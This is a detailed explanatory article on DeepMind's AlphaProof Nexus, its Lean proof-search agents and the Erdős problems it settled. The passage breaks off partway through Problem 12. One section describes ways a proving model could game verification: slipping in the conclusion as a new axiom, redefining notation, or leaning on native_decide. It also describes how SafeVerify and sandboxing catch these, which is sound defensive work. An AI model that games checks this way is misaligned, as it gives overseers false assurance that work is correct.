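# AlphaProof Nexus and the nine open Erdős problems it solved in 2026

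## Erdős problems, computer-checked proof and the May 2026 announcement

AlphaProof Nexus is an AI system from Google DeepMind that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. It writes the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are code, so a computer can check every step. DeepMind announced the system on 21 May 2026 in a preprint, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026). The main result concerns the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. DeepMind ran the system on 353 open Erdős problems that already had a Lean version, and it settled 9. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences, answered a question in algebraic geometry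 and improved a known bound in optimization. DeepMind put the cost at a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem.

The number nine counts Lean statements, and one Erdős problem can have several, for its separate parts or for variants of the question. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, trace the nine statements to seven numbered problems. Five of the seven now count as solved. Problems 12 and 138 remain open, because the system settled only two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138.

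DeepMind posted a revised preprint on 8 June, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed article in October. By then AI companies had released proofs on better-known questions, including a special case of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, as the Science Media Center Germany noted in its introduction to *KI in der Mathematik* (2026), a set of comments by Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus. The *Science* article is therefore best read as an account of the state of the field in May.

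### Erdős, Bloom's catalogue and the word "open"

Erdős (1913–1996) spent years at a time living out of a suitcase and staying with friends, and he posed problems wherever he went, in papers and in letters. He often offered his own money for a solution, a token $10 or $25 for some problems and thousands of dollars for those he thought important or hard. Most of the problems are in number theory, which studies the whole numbers, or in combinatorics and graph theory, which deal with finite arrangements and networks.

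Erdős wrote over a thousand papers, and nobody had gathered his questions in one place until Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a list for his own use in early 2023. Bloom put a couple of hundred problems on a website, expecting that perhaps nobody would visit it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Erdős was sometimes vague, so Bloom had to decide which version of a question made the most sense. In August 2025 he added a comment section, and a community of professionals, students and hobbyists formed around it. By 17 October 2026 the catalogue held 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved and 645 open, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a site that charts the catalogue's history.

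"Open" in this catalogue means that Bloom and the people who help him do not know of a solution. Bloom warns in a disclaimer that the status is his current belief and that papers he has not seen may already settle the question. On Christmas morning 2025, for example, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof of problem 333, believing it to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper.

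A problem that is truly open may be so simply because hardly anyone has tried it. The unit distance problem of 1946, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly 1 apart, was famous and the subject of numerous papers. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom describe many of the problems that AI has solved as obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website popularised them, with solutions that only modified well-known techniques. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the catalogue, where he writes that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". He warns, in the passage that The Decoder reported in *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, that if a problem sat unsolved for 50 years, the most likely explanation is that nobody seriously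 worked on it.

Two of the nine problems date from 1970, and Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* correctly notes that they had stayed open for 56 years. That figure alone is almost no evidence of how hard they were.

### A small theorem in Lean

Here is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, with the proof not quite finished:

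```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use m + n
  sorry
```

The part before `:= by` is the statement. It concerns two natural numbers *a* and *b* (ℕ stands for 0, 1, 2 and so on). The assumptions are that *a* is twice some number *m* and *b* is twice some number *n*, and the conclusion is that *a* + *b* is twice some number *k*.

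The rest is the proof, a series of tactics, which are commands for elementary steps. Lean keeps track of the goals, which are the statements still to be proved, and of the facts available for proving them. The two `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions into the facts *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*. The line `use m + n` supplies *m* + *n* as the required *k*, which leaves one goal, *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*). Lean requires a proof even of this obvious equation, and `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof. The file compiles with `sorry` in place, but Lean gives a warning. Replacing `sorry` with `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, completes the proof.

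The placeholder lets a mathematician or a program outline a long argument first and fill in the gaps later. The DeepMind agents work on such unfinished files, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call proof sketches.

If a proof contains no `sorry` and compiles, that is about as strong a guarantee as mathematics offers. Lean turns the tactics into a fully detailed proof, and a core program, the kernel, checks that proof against the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Readers still have to trust the kernel and the axioms, which are the assumptions a proof takes for granted. Lean has three standard axioms, and a `sorry` adds another, `sorryAx`, in place of whatever is missing. A careful checker therefore looks up which axioms a finished theorem depends on and rejects the theorem if it uses any beyond the standard three. Adamczewski and Bloom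 apply this rule in their own benchmark.

The guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean, which may not mean what its author intended. Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean is called formalization, and a translation that loses the intended meaning is a misformalization. For example, the natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0. The claim that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, because the left side is 3 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. An AI prover searching for a counterexample to a conjecture could find one that depends on a quirk like this, and the compiler would accept it.

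### Formal Conjectures

The 353 Erdős statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection that DeepMind released in May 2025 and that outside contributors help to extend. Each open problem there is a theorem with the placeholder `sorry` where its proof should be, and solving the problem means replacing the placeholder with a proof. The collection has since grown to 7,559 statements (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Conjectures*). Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are solved problems, most of which still lack a Lean proof. The remaining 2,994 are supporting statements, many of them small tests that a new definition behaves as it should. Besides Bloom's catalogue, the contributors draw on OEIS, Wikipedia and several published lists of open problems.

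Getting the statements right takes a lot of work. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review each contribution. Automatic provers also regularly try to prove and to disprove the entries, and a success usually reveals a mistake in the statement. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far.

Some of the faults are in the original question. Problem 978 takes a polynomial *f* of degree *k* and asks whether infinitely many of its values are free of (*k* − 2)-th powers, meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides them. Attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question lacked several hypotheses. If there is a prime *p* for which *p*^(*k*−2) divides *f*(*n*) for every *n*, the answer is no, but for a reason unrelated to what Erdős was asking. The refined wording excludes that case. Mathematicians writing on paper leave readers to infer such exclusions,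 but a Lean statement has to include them explicitly.

### Upper, lower and natural density

The word "density" caused this sort of trouble in DeepMind's own results. Density measures what share of the positive integers a set *A* takes up. *A*(*N*) is the number of elements of *A* that are at most *N*. If the fraction *A*(*N*)/*N* approaches a single value as *N* grows, that value is the natural density of *A*. For the even numbers, it is 1/2.

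The fraction may never settle, though. Take the numbers whose first digit is 1. Up to 999 there are 111 of them (the number 1, then 10 to 19, then 100 to 199), or about 11%. Now a thousand more arrive in a row, and at 1,999 the share is 1,111 out of 1,999, about 56%. None of the next 8,000 numbers qualifies, so by 9,999 the share has sunk back to 11%, and the same swing repeats at every further power of ten. For such sets mathematicians use two numbers:

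$$\underline{d}(A)=\liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac{A(N)}{N},\qquad \overline{d}(A)=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\frac{A(N)}{N}.$$

The first is the lower density, the smallest value that the fraction keeps coming arbitrarily close to, and the second is the upper density, the largest such value. In the example, they are 1/9 and 5/9. Since they differ, the set has no natural density.

A question about "positive density" can therefore be read in three ways, and the answers may differ. Adamczewski and Bloom report that DeepMind's agent disproved the claim in the first part of problem 741 for natural density and proved it for upper density, and that the version for lower density is still open.

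### What AI had done before

DeepMind had two earlier systems to build on. AlphaProof learned to prove Lean statements by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. In 2024 it and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, runs an evolutionary search over computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, the results are scored automatically, and the better programs are used to start the next round. This suits problems whose answer is an object that can be scored. As Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *LeanMarathon*, AlphaEvolve's outputs are programs and constructions, and a high-scoring construction does not by itself prove a general theorem.

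Much of the AI work on Erdős problems was done in ordinary language, and some of the first successes were more like literature searches than discoveries. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney noticed that ChatGPT could find references he had missed. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave to work at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*.

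New proofs followed within months. By 4 January 2026 Barreto and his friend Liam Price had obtained a solution to problem 728 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an older one. Barreto checked it with Aristotle, a Lean prover from the startup Harmonic. Later that month a team led by DeepMind reported running Aletheia, a research agent that writes its proofs in prose, on 700 entries marked open in Bloom's catalogue. It found four new solutions and nine older ones that had been forgotten. On 20 May, the day before DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus preprint, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, a bigger mathematical result than anything in the preprint. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most selective journals in the field, "without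 any hesitation".

A proof in prose needs expert readers, who are scarce. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research questions, needed thirty referees for the 39 submissions in its second round. Formalizing the proof afterwards is an alternative, but it is also slow. Zhang and colleagues built a team of AI agents to do this and tried it on two papers about four Erdős problems. The agents had to prove 258 lemmas and theorems in Lean to establish seven main results. A commercial agent working alone failed on both papers after tens of hours.

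AlphaProof Nexus searches for proofs directly in Lean, so Lean has already checked a finished proof before anyone reads it. Another system, Aristotle, had already solved an open Erdős problem this way when Boris Alexeev used it to prove problem 124 from its statement in Formal Conjectures. (The statement mistakenly included an extra hypothesis, but the proof did not need it.) DeepMind ran AlphaProof Nexus on a whole collection of problems, in what Tsoukalas and colleagues describe as the first large-scale evaluation of formal proof search on open problems. They could therefore publish the failures along with the successes. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", which leaves outsiders unable to work out a success rate. The published results for AlphaProof Nexus give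 a rate of about 2.5% for the Erdős statements and 9% for the OEIS conjectures.

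## How AlphaProof Nexus searches for a proof and checks it

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents from the AlphaProof Nexus framework. Agent A, the basic one, is a language model in a loop with the Lean compiler. Agent B adds AlphaProof to this loop as a tool. Agent C lacks AlphaProof, but its copies of the language model work from a shared pool of unfinished proofs. Agent D, the full-featured one, has both AlphaProof and the shared pool, and DeepMind used it for the open problems. DeepMind later used the other three to find out how much of Agent D's design had been necessary.

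Outsiders cannot run AlphaProof Nexus. In comments written with colleagues, Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich calls the publication of the proofs exemplary but points out that the system is not public. However, DeepMind published pseudocode, the main settings and condensed versions of the prompts, which are detailed enough for readers to follow a search from start to finish.

### The input file

A run starts from a Lean file containing the target theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and any imports and definitions the theorem needs. Here is a made-up example in the same style, for the question of whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every natural number *n*.

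```lean
import Mathlib

-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def verdict : Prop :=
  -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END

theorem always_prime :
    verdict ↔ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

`Prop` is Lean's type for statements, and ↔ means "if and only if". The markers are comments, so Lean ignores them, but the agent may edit only between a START and the matching END. Inside an EVOLVE-BLOCK, the agent can add lemmas, definitions and proof steps. An EVOLVE-VALUE encloses a single expression that the agent can replace. The wording of the theorem is outside all the markers, so it stays fixed.

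In this example the replaceable value is the answer to the question. Adamczewski (2026) explains in *OEIS OPEN*, a benchmark built from DeepMind's OEIS conjectures, that DeepMind's own files use the same device. The theorem amounts to the conjecture if the agent enters `True` and to its negation if the agent enters `False`. A single search can therefore look for both a proof and a disproof, which is useful when nobody knows which exists.

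Lean would also accept a useless third entry in the toy file, the question itself, because every statement is equivalent to itself, so a person has to check the value in a finished file. After each Erdős problem was solved, DeepMind's experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original question.

The value doesn't have to be yes or no. For the optimization result, DeepMind put the markers around a schedule of algorithm settings, and the agent searched for a good schedule and a proof about it at the same time. Users can also supply background reading in prose, or known facts from the field as Lean code.

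### The basic agent

Agent A runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model from February 2026 that writes the proofs in all four agents. Each copy is a prover subagent that gets the same file as the others and works alone, in sessions DeepMind calls episodes.

At the start of an episode, the model receives a prompt containing the current file, then reasons about the problem in ordinary language. To try an idea, it calls a search-and-replace tool with a passage from the file and its replacement. The software makes the edit and compiles the file. If Lean finds an error, the model receives the error message and tries to repair the passage. If the file compiles, the model moves on to the next gap. Because each edit replaces only a small passage, the model doesn't have to write out the whole file every time, which matters once a proof gets long.

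On the toy problem, a subagent might enter `True` first, look for a general argument and get nowhere. Small cases would encourage it, since the formula gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39. At *n* = 40, though, it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The subagent would then change the value to `False` and finish the proof like this:

```lean
def verdict : Prop := False

theorem always_prime :
    verdict ↔ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
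  constructor
  · intro h
    exact False.elim h
  · intro h
    have h40 := h 40
    norm_num at h40
```

The tactic `constructor` splits the equivalence into its two directions. The first direction starts from `False`, from which anything follows. The second assumes that the formula always gives a prime, applies the assumption to 40, and uses `norm_num`, a tactic for numerical calculation, to find the contradiction.

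A hard problem can take many episodes, and only the file carries over from one to the next. When the model ends an episode with a `sorry` still in place, it adds a comment summarizing its findings. The next episode starts a new conversation with that saved sketch, so any idea that the model worked out in its reasoning but left out of the file is lost. If the final version of the file does not compile, or fails a check that the theorem is intact, the software discards the episode and returns to the previous sketch.

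Programmers call this arrangement a Ralph loop. The developer Geoffrey Huntley named it in 2025 after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*, and used it to run a coding agent repeatedly on the same task.

Much of the prompt is meant to stop the model from giving up. DeepMind instructs it to use its tools exhaustively and to work as if there were no next session. If the model gets stuck, it should study special cases, or state a variant of the problem as a new lemma and try to prove that. DeepMind also warns the model that the problem may be open, and cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

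All the subagents stop as soon as one finds a proof. Until then they share nothing, so ten of them can use their whole budget on the same failing approach. But the design is easy for others to rebuild. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it at Meta in *h1*, adding tools for searching Mathlib and a separate step that condenses each failed round into notes for the next.

### AlphaProof as a tool for subgoals

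Gemini is better suited to planning a proof than to working out its small steps, and agent B passes some of those steps to AlphaProof. DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning on 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean, according to Nature Asia. AlphaProof works on one goal at a time. It tries a tactic, gets the remaining goals from Lean, and tries further tactics on those, building a tree of possible continuations as a chess program does with moves.

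DeepMind runs AlphaProof in the mode that uses the least computing power, typically with a time limit and a limit of 400 simulations, or passes through the search tree, per goal. AlphaProof also has a far more intensive mode, which produced some of its olympiad results. In that mode, it generates variants of a hard problem and trains on them before attempting the original. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not use this mode because they preferred to give the computing power to Gemini.

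In the published pseudocode, one call sends AlphaProof every unsolved goal in the sketch. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure for each goal. A proof directly replaces the goal's `sorry` placeholder in the file, while disproofs and failures go back to Gemini as text.

A disproof can save a subagent a lot of work. Suppose it has entered `True` in the toy file and left the claim about primes as a gap. A disproof from AlphaProof shows that the gap can't be filled and that `True` is the wrong value. A failure is harder to interpret. The goal may be false, true but too hard to prove, or too large for 400 simulations, in which case the remedy is to split it into smaller goals.

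In the prompt for this version of the subagent, DeepMind therefore tells Gemini to leave only small gaps from the start. Gemini must not use one `sorry` to cover several steps of reasoning, and it must break down even steps that look straightforward. It should also remove irrelevant hypotheses from a goal before leaving it for AlphaProof, so that AlphaProof has less to search through.

### A score for unfinished proofs

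In agents A and B, each subagent can only continue its own sketch and cannot use a better approach found by another. Agent C adds a shared database, called the population. Every subagent adds its sketches to the population and draws the starting point for its next episode from it. Tsoukalas and colleagues took the idea from AlphaEvolve, and agent C reuses some of AlphaEvolve's components.

Evolution needs some way of telling better candidates from worse ones. AlphaEvolve can measure its programs, so one that runs 2% faster counts as a small improvement. But a Lean proof is either complete or it isn't, and every sketch in the population has failed that test, so the test can't rank them. *ProofEvolve* (2026), a later system for evolving Lean proofs, has the further difficulty that a small edit can break a previously useful candidate.

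A raw count of the gaps that remain in a sketch, or of the subgoals that Lean has accepted, can be a badly misleading substitute, although *ProofEvolve* does select partial proofs by their accepted subgoals. In the toy problem, a sketch could correctly prove the cases *n* = 0 to 39 as forty separate lemmas and be no closer to a proof that the formula always gives a prime, since there is none. A sketch with one gap can also be further from a proof than a sketch with eight, if the one gap contains the entire problem and the eight need only routine calculations.

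DeepMind uses another language model to judge which sketches look promising. While the provers work, separate rater subagents repeatedly take seven sketches from the population and rank them from best to worst. The raters run on Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is faster and cheaper than the model that writes the proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose seven to balance getting more information from each call against keeping the prompt short.

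The rating prompt in effect sets out DeepMind's view of what makes a good unfinished proof. The first criterion is strategy, which should extend to the full theorem, and brute-force calculation counts against it. The second is the kind of gaps that remain. A rater should tolerate a gap in a standard technical step but not one in place of the key insight, which the prompt labels a "miracle". A sketch with acceptable gaps rates higher than a sketch with no gaps and a dead-end strategy, even if AlphaProof has failed to close those gaps. Logical correctness comes third, though a false assertion or a circular argument is a serious flaw wherever it occurs.

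### From rankings to ratings

The raters produce a pile of separate rankings, each covering at most seven sketches, and the rankings may contradict one another. To turn them into one number per sketch, DeepMind uses the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings. It assigns each sketch *s* a hidden strength λ<sub>*s*</sub>, a positive number. The chance that a sketch comes first is its strength divided by the total strength of the group. The chance that another comes second is worked out in the same way among those left, and so on down. For seven sketches in the order 1 to 7,

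$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ 7)=\prod_{i=1}^{7}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_{i+1}+\dots+\lambda_7}.$$

If only two sketches compete, with strengths 3 and 1, the stronger one should win three times out of four.

The software works backwards from the observed rankings to the strengths that could plausibly have produced them. It draws 1,000 random samples of each sketch's strength, in proportion to how well they fit, and takes the average. A rescaling then gives a number like a chess player's Elo rating:

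$$\text{Elo}_s = 1200+400\,\log_{10}\lambda_s.$$

Sketches with strengths 0.1, 1 and 10 have ratings of 800, 1200 and 1600. A 400-point lead therefore means ten-to-one odds in a direct comparison, as in chess. The two sketches with strengths 3 and 1 would be about 191 points apart.

The software picks each rater's seven sketches mostly from the strongest and the newest in the population. For each of the seven places, it draws a random plausible strength for every sketch and picks the sketch with the highest draw. This usually selects a strong sketch, but a sketch that has had few comparisons has a wide range of plausible strengths, so it sometimes gets a very high draw. If the same sketch is picked more than once, the software gives the spare places to the sketches with the most uncertain strengths.

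The ratings come from a fairly small language model assessing mathematics that nobody has done yet. If the raters favor elegant plans that don't work, the search will waste time on them. It will not produce a false theorem, though, because the ratings only affect which sketch the provers work on next, and Lean still has to accept the result.

### Which sketch comes next

Always continuing the top-rated sketch would be a mistake, because the ratings are rough and the whole population would soon descend from one idea. DeepMind uses a rule of the kind that its game-playing program AlphaZero used to decide which moves to examine, known as P-UCB. It first discards everything outside the 64 highest-rated sketches. It rescales the ratings of the survivors to run from 0 to 1, and calls the rescaled rating *q*. Each sketch then gets the score

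$$\text{score}=q+0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}}{v+1},$$

where *v* is the number of times that a subagent has already started from this sketch, and the sum is the number of such visits to all the surviving sketches together. The second term is a bonus for neglected sketches. It shrinks as a sketch gets visits of its own and grows slowly while the visits go elsewhere.

For example, when the total is 100 visits, the square root is 10. If sketch X, one of the 64, has a rating of *q* = 0.9 and 19 visits, its bonus is 0.2 × 10 / 20 = 0.1, for a score of 1.0. If sketch Y has a rating of only *q* = 0.55 but just 3 visits, its bonus is 0.2 × 10 / 4 = 0.5, for a score of 1.05. Sketch Y therefore gets the next visit despite its much lower rating. That visit lowers its bonus to about 0.4 and its score to about 0.95, which is below X's score.

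The constant 0.2 is large enough to favor new sketches strongly. An unvisited sketch has *v* = 0 and gets the entire square root times 0.2, which is 2 after 100 visits in total. A sketch with one visit gets half that bonus, so even with a perfect rating it cannot score above 2. After more than 100 visits, any unvisited sketch in the top 64 therefore outranks every visited one, regardless of their ratings. Much of the ratings' effect comes from determining which sketches enter the top 64. DeepMind chose both 0.2 and 64 by trial and error.

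### An episode of the full-featured agent

Agent D combines the population with AlphaProof and normally runs ten prover subagents at once. The subagents and raters run asynchronously, so subagents start new episodes while raters are still comparing the results of old ones.

Each episode begins with a parent sketch, chosen by the rule above, and two other sketches for inspiration. Gemini receives the parent's code and written plan, along with what AlphaProof proved and failed to prove in the earlier attempts. To keep the population varied, the software also adds a randomly chosen instruction, such as to decompose the unsolved goals, combine ideas from earlier attempts, or try something completely new.

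In each episode, Gemini can make up to 90 edits and 5 calls to AlphaProof. For the Erdős problems, DeepMind stopped the search if 3,000 episodes produced no proof, so a single problem could take up to 270,000 edits.

When an episode ends, the software first confirms that the sketch compiles and that the target theorem is unchanged. It then looks up each goal that still has a `sorry` in a cache of every subgoal that AlphaProof has proved or disproved for any sketch in the population. Ten subagents working on one theorem often need the same lemma, and with the cache AlphaProof has to settle it only once. The match must be exact, including the hypotheses available at that point in the proof. The software sends goals that aren't in the cache to AlphaProof for a last attempt. If any remain open, the sketch enters the population with its gaps and AlphaProof's feedback on each, and the raters then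 rate it.

Tsoukalas and colleagues published part of a log from problem 125, which concerns sums of numbers with restricted digits in bases 3 and 4. Gemini first reasons informally about the problem. It then calls AlphaProof on the open goals of its sketch, and AlphaProof proves all but one. Gemini replaces that goal with three simpler lemmas and calls AlphaProof again, which proves all the remaining goals. Gemini then summarizes the attempt in plain English.

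In this case AlphaProof failed only because the lemma was too big, though Gemini had to guess that this was the reason. Gemini split the lemma into smaller parts, and AlphaProof filled in details that Gemini would otherwise have had to write and debug line by line. DeepMind picked the log as an illustration, so most sessions were probably less tidy. In a typical failed search, the last goal is as hard as the original problem and does not split into easy lemmas.

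### The final check

A file that compiles without a `sorry` can still fail to prove the intended theorem. The simplest way to cheat is to add the desired conclusion to an EVOLVE-BLOCK as a new axiom and then cite it. Lean permits this because mathematicians sometimes have good reasons to add axioms. A subtler way is to put new notation above the theorem that changes its meaning without changing its text. A model can do either without intending to deceive, because it has instructions to remove the gaps and thousands of episodes in which it might find a shortcut.

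DeepMind therefore passes each candidate through SafeVerify, an open-source checker. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify takes two compiled files, the original with its gaps and the submission meant to fill them. It runs every declaration in both files through Lean's kernel again, which catches any that were added without a proper check. For each theorem in the original, it then looks for one in the submission with the same name and compiled statement. Because it compares the compiled statements and not their text, the notation trick fails.

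Definitions must also match the original, except those that contained a `sorry` there. In the toy file, this rule lets the agent fill in `verdict` but would stop it from rewriting a definition that the question depends on.

Finally, SafeVerify lists the axioms each result depends on and allows only the three standard ones: `propext`, which makes equivalent statements equal; `Quot.sound`, which lets Lean treat related objects as equal; and `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice. This rule catches any leftover `sorry`. It also excludes proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code, because they depend on a further axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. The tactic is fast, but it produces no proof for the kernel to check, so readers would have to trust the compiler too.

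SafeVerify does not recheck imported libraries, so its verdict depends on Mathlib being correct. It also cannot stop a malicious file from running code during compilation and tampering with the computer, so its documentation recommends compiling in a sandbox. DeepMind compiles and validates proofs inside isolated containers.

Adamczewski's benchmark gives some evidence of how reliable SafeVerify is. SafeVerify had accepted solutions by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 147 of the OEIS conjectures, and Adamczewski ran all of the model's submissions through a second checker, Comparator. Comparator rejected the solutions to five of these conjectures, all of which had an unusual defect in their Lean statements. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources, which brought the total to 144.

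## Erdős problem 12: sets in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones

Two of the nine Lean statements that AlphaProof Nexus settled are parts of a single problem, number 12 in Bloom's catalogue. It goes back to a five-page paper. Erdős and Sárközi (1970), in *On the divisibility properties of sequences of integers*, studied sets of positive integers in which no element divides the sum of two larger elements. (Later authors spell the second name Sárközy.)

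The set {7, 8, 9, 10} satisfies this condition. The sums of two elements larger than 7 are 17, 18 and 19, and 7 divides none of them. The only sum of two elements larger than 8 is 19, which 8 does not divide. Adding 6 to the set would violate the condition, because 6 divides 8 + 10.

The first set works because it is the top third of the numbers from 1 to 10. If every element is greater than 2*n*/3 and at most *n*, then for *b* and *c* larger than *a*, the sum *b* + *c* is more than 2*a* and less than 3*a*, so *a* does not divide it. Bedert (2023) proved in *On a problem of Erdős and Sárközy about sequences* that for large *n*, no permitted set of numbers up to *n* has more elements than this top third. Erdős had offered $100 for a slightly weaker result.

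An infinite set has no top third to hide in, and each element restricts all the later ones. Erdős and Sárközi proved that an infinite set obeying the rule must have density 0. Problem 12 asks how thin it has to be. With *A*(*N*) again standing for the number of elements up to *N*, the three parts are:

- (i) Is there an infinite set obeying the rule for which *A*(*N*) is at least some fixed positive multiple of √*N* for all large *N*?
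- (ii) Is there a constant *c* > 0 such that every infinite set obeying the rule has *A*(*N*) < *N*<sup>1−*c*</sup> for infinitely many *N*?
- (iii) If you add up 1/*a* over all elements *a* of such a set, is the total always finite?

Erdős and Sárközi guessed that the answers to (ii) and (iii) were "probably" yes. DeepMind's agent proved that the answer is yes to (i) and no to (ii).

### Two examples from 1970 and what followed

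The 1970 paper contains two infinite sets that have this property. One consists of the squares of the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, starting with 9, 49, 121 and 361. If such a prime divides a sum of two squares, it divides both of the numbers being squared. So 9 cannot divide 49 + 121, since 3 divides neither 7 nor 11. The set has about √*N*/log *N* elements up to *N*, a little too few for part (i). Erdős and Sárközi wrote that they had "not been able to do better."

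The other example, on the same page, is a series of blocks built from numbers *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>3</sub>, … that grow very fast. Each block contains every number between *y*<sub>*i*</sub> and 1.5*y*<sub>*i*</sub> that leaves remainder 1 when divided by the factorial of 2*y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>. Inside a block, the top-third argument applies. Between blocks, the factorial is a multiple of every earlier element *a*, so elements of later blocks leave remainder 1 when divided by *a*, and a sum involving one of them is never a multiple of *a*. At the end of a block this set can be almost as dense as you like. But the next block has to start far beyond an enormous factorial, and by then *A*(*N*) is far below √*N*.

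Tsoukalas and colleagues word part (i) loosely in their table of solved problems. They ask only that *A*(*N*)/√*N* exceed a positive constant "infinitely often", which the 1970 blocks already achieve. The open question was whether this can hold for *all* large *N*. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 12*, the documentation page for the problem in Formal Conjectures, states this harder version as a lim inf, with a reference to Bloom's catalogue. The theorem the agent proved also uses this version, so the agent did answer the open question.

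In a copy of the documentation from January 2026, Google DeepMind makes a similar mistake with two theorems about sets in which no two elements share a prime factor. For such sets, Tomasz Schoen proved in 2001 that *A*(*N*) < 2*N*<sup>2/3</sup> for infinitely many *N*, and Baier (2004), in *A note on P-sets*, lowered the bound to just over 3*N*<sup>2/3</sup>/log *N*, also for infinitely many *N*. The documentation gives both as bounds for all large *N*. They are false in that form, and the set of primes in the 1970 blocks is a counterexample.

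Schoen and Baier had thus confirmed the guess in part (ii) for one kind of set. On part (i), Erdős asked several times for a denser set than the squares of primes, and in particular whether the *n*th element could stay below *n*². In *On Erdős and Sárközy's sequences with Property P* (2016), Elsholtz and Planitzer multiplied several of these squares together, combined the products for different numbers of primes, and gave each product an extra factor to mark which group it came from. Their set has about √*N*/√(log *N*) elements up to *N*, apart from smaller factors in the denominator. This was the first big improvement since 1970, but it still fell short of √*N*.

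### Part (i): keeping the blocks apart

DeepMind's agent returned to building the set from blocks. It assigned the odd primes to the blocks in order, with 3 for the first, 5 for the second, and so on. Every element of a block is a multiple of that block's prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by the prime of any earlier block.

The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that such numbers exist. It says that you can prescribe remainders for several divisors at once, as long as no two of the divisors share a factor. If *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is the product of the first *i* odd primes, exactly one number *C*<sub>*i*</sub> from 0 to *V*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1 has the remainders required for block *i*, and adding multiples of *V*<sub>*i*</sub> gives all the others. Here are some small numbers of the right kind:

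| Block | Remainder for 3 | Remainder for 5 | Remainder for 7 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | any | any | 30, 33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | any | 310, 325, 340 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5,341, 5,446, 5,551 |

If *b* and *c* are larger than *a* and at least one of them is from a later block than *a*, then *a* cannot divide *b* + *c*. Every multiple of *a* is divisible by *p*, the prime belonging to *a*'s block, but *b* + *c* is not. Elements from later blocks leave remainder 1 when divided by *p*, and elements from *a*'s block leave 0, so *b* + *c* leaves 1 or 2 because *p* is at least 3. For example, 310 can't divide 340 + 5,341, because that sum ends in 1 and every multiple of 310 ends in 0.

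### Part (i): inside a block

That leaves the case where *a*, *b* and *c* all come from the same block. The agent makes each block narrow enough that one starting at *P*<sub>*i*</sub> ends before 1.1*P*<sub>*i*</sub>. Then *b* + *c* lies between 2*P*<sub>*i*</sub> and 2.2*P*<sub>*i*</sub>, and (*b* + *c*)/*a* lies between about 1.8 and 2.2. If *a* divides *b* + *c*, the quotient must be 2, so 2*a* = *b* + *c* and *a* is exactly halfway between *b* and *c*.

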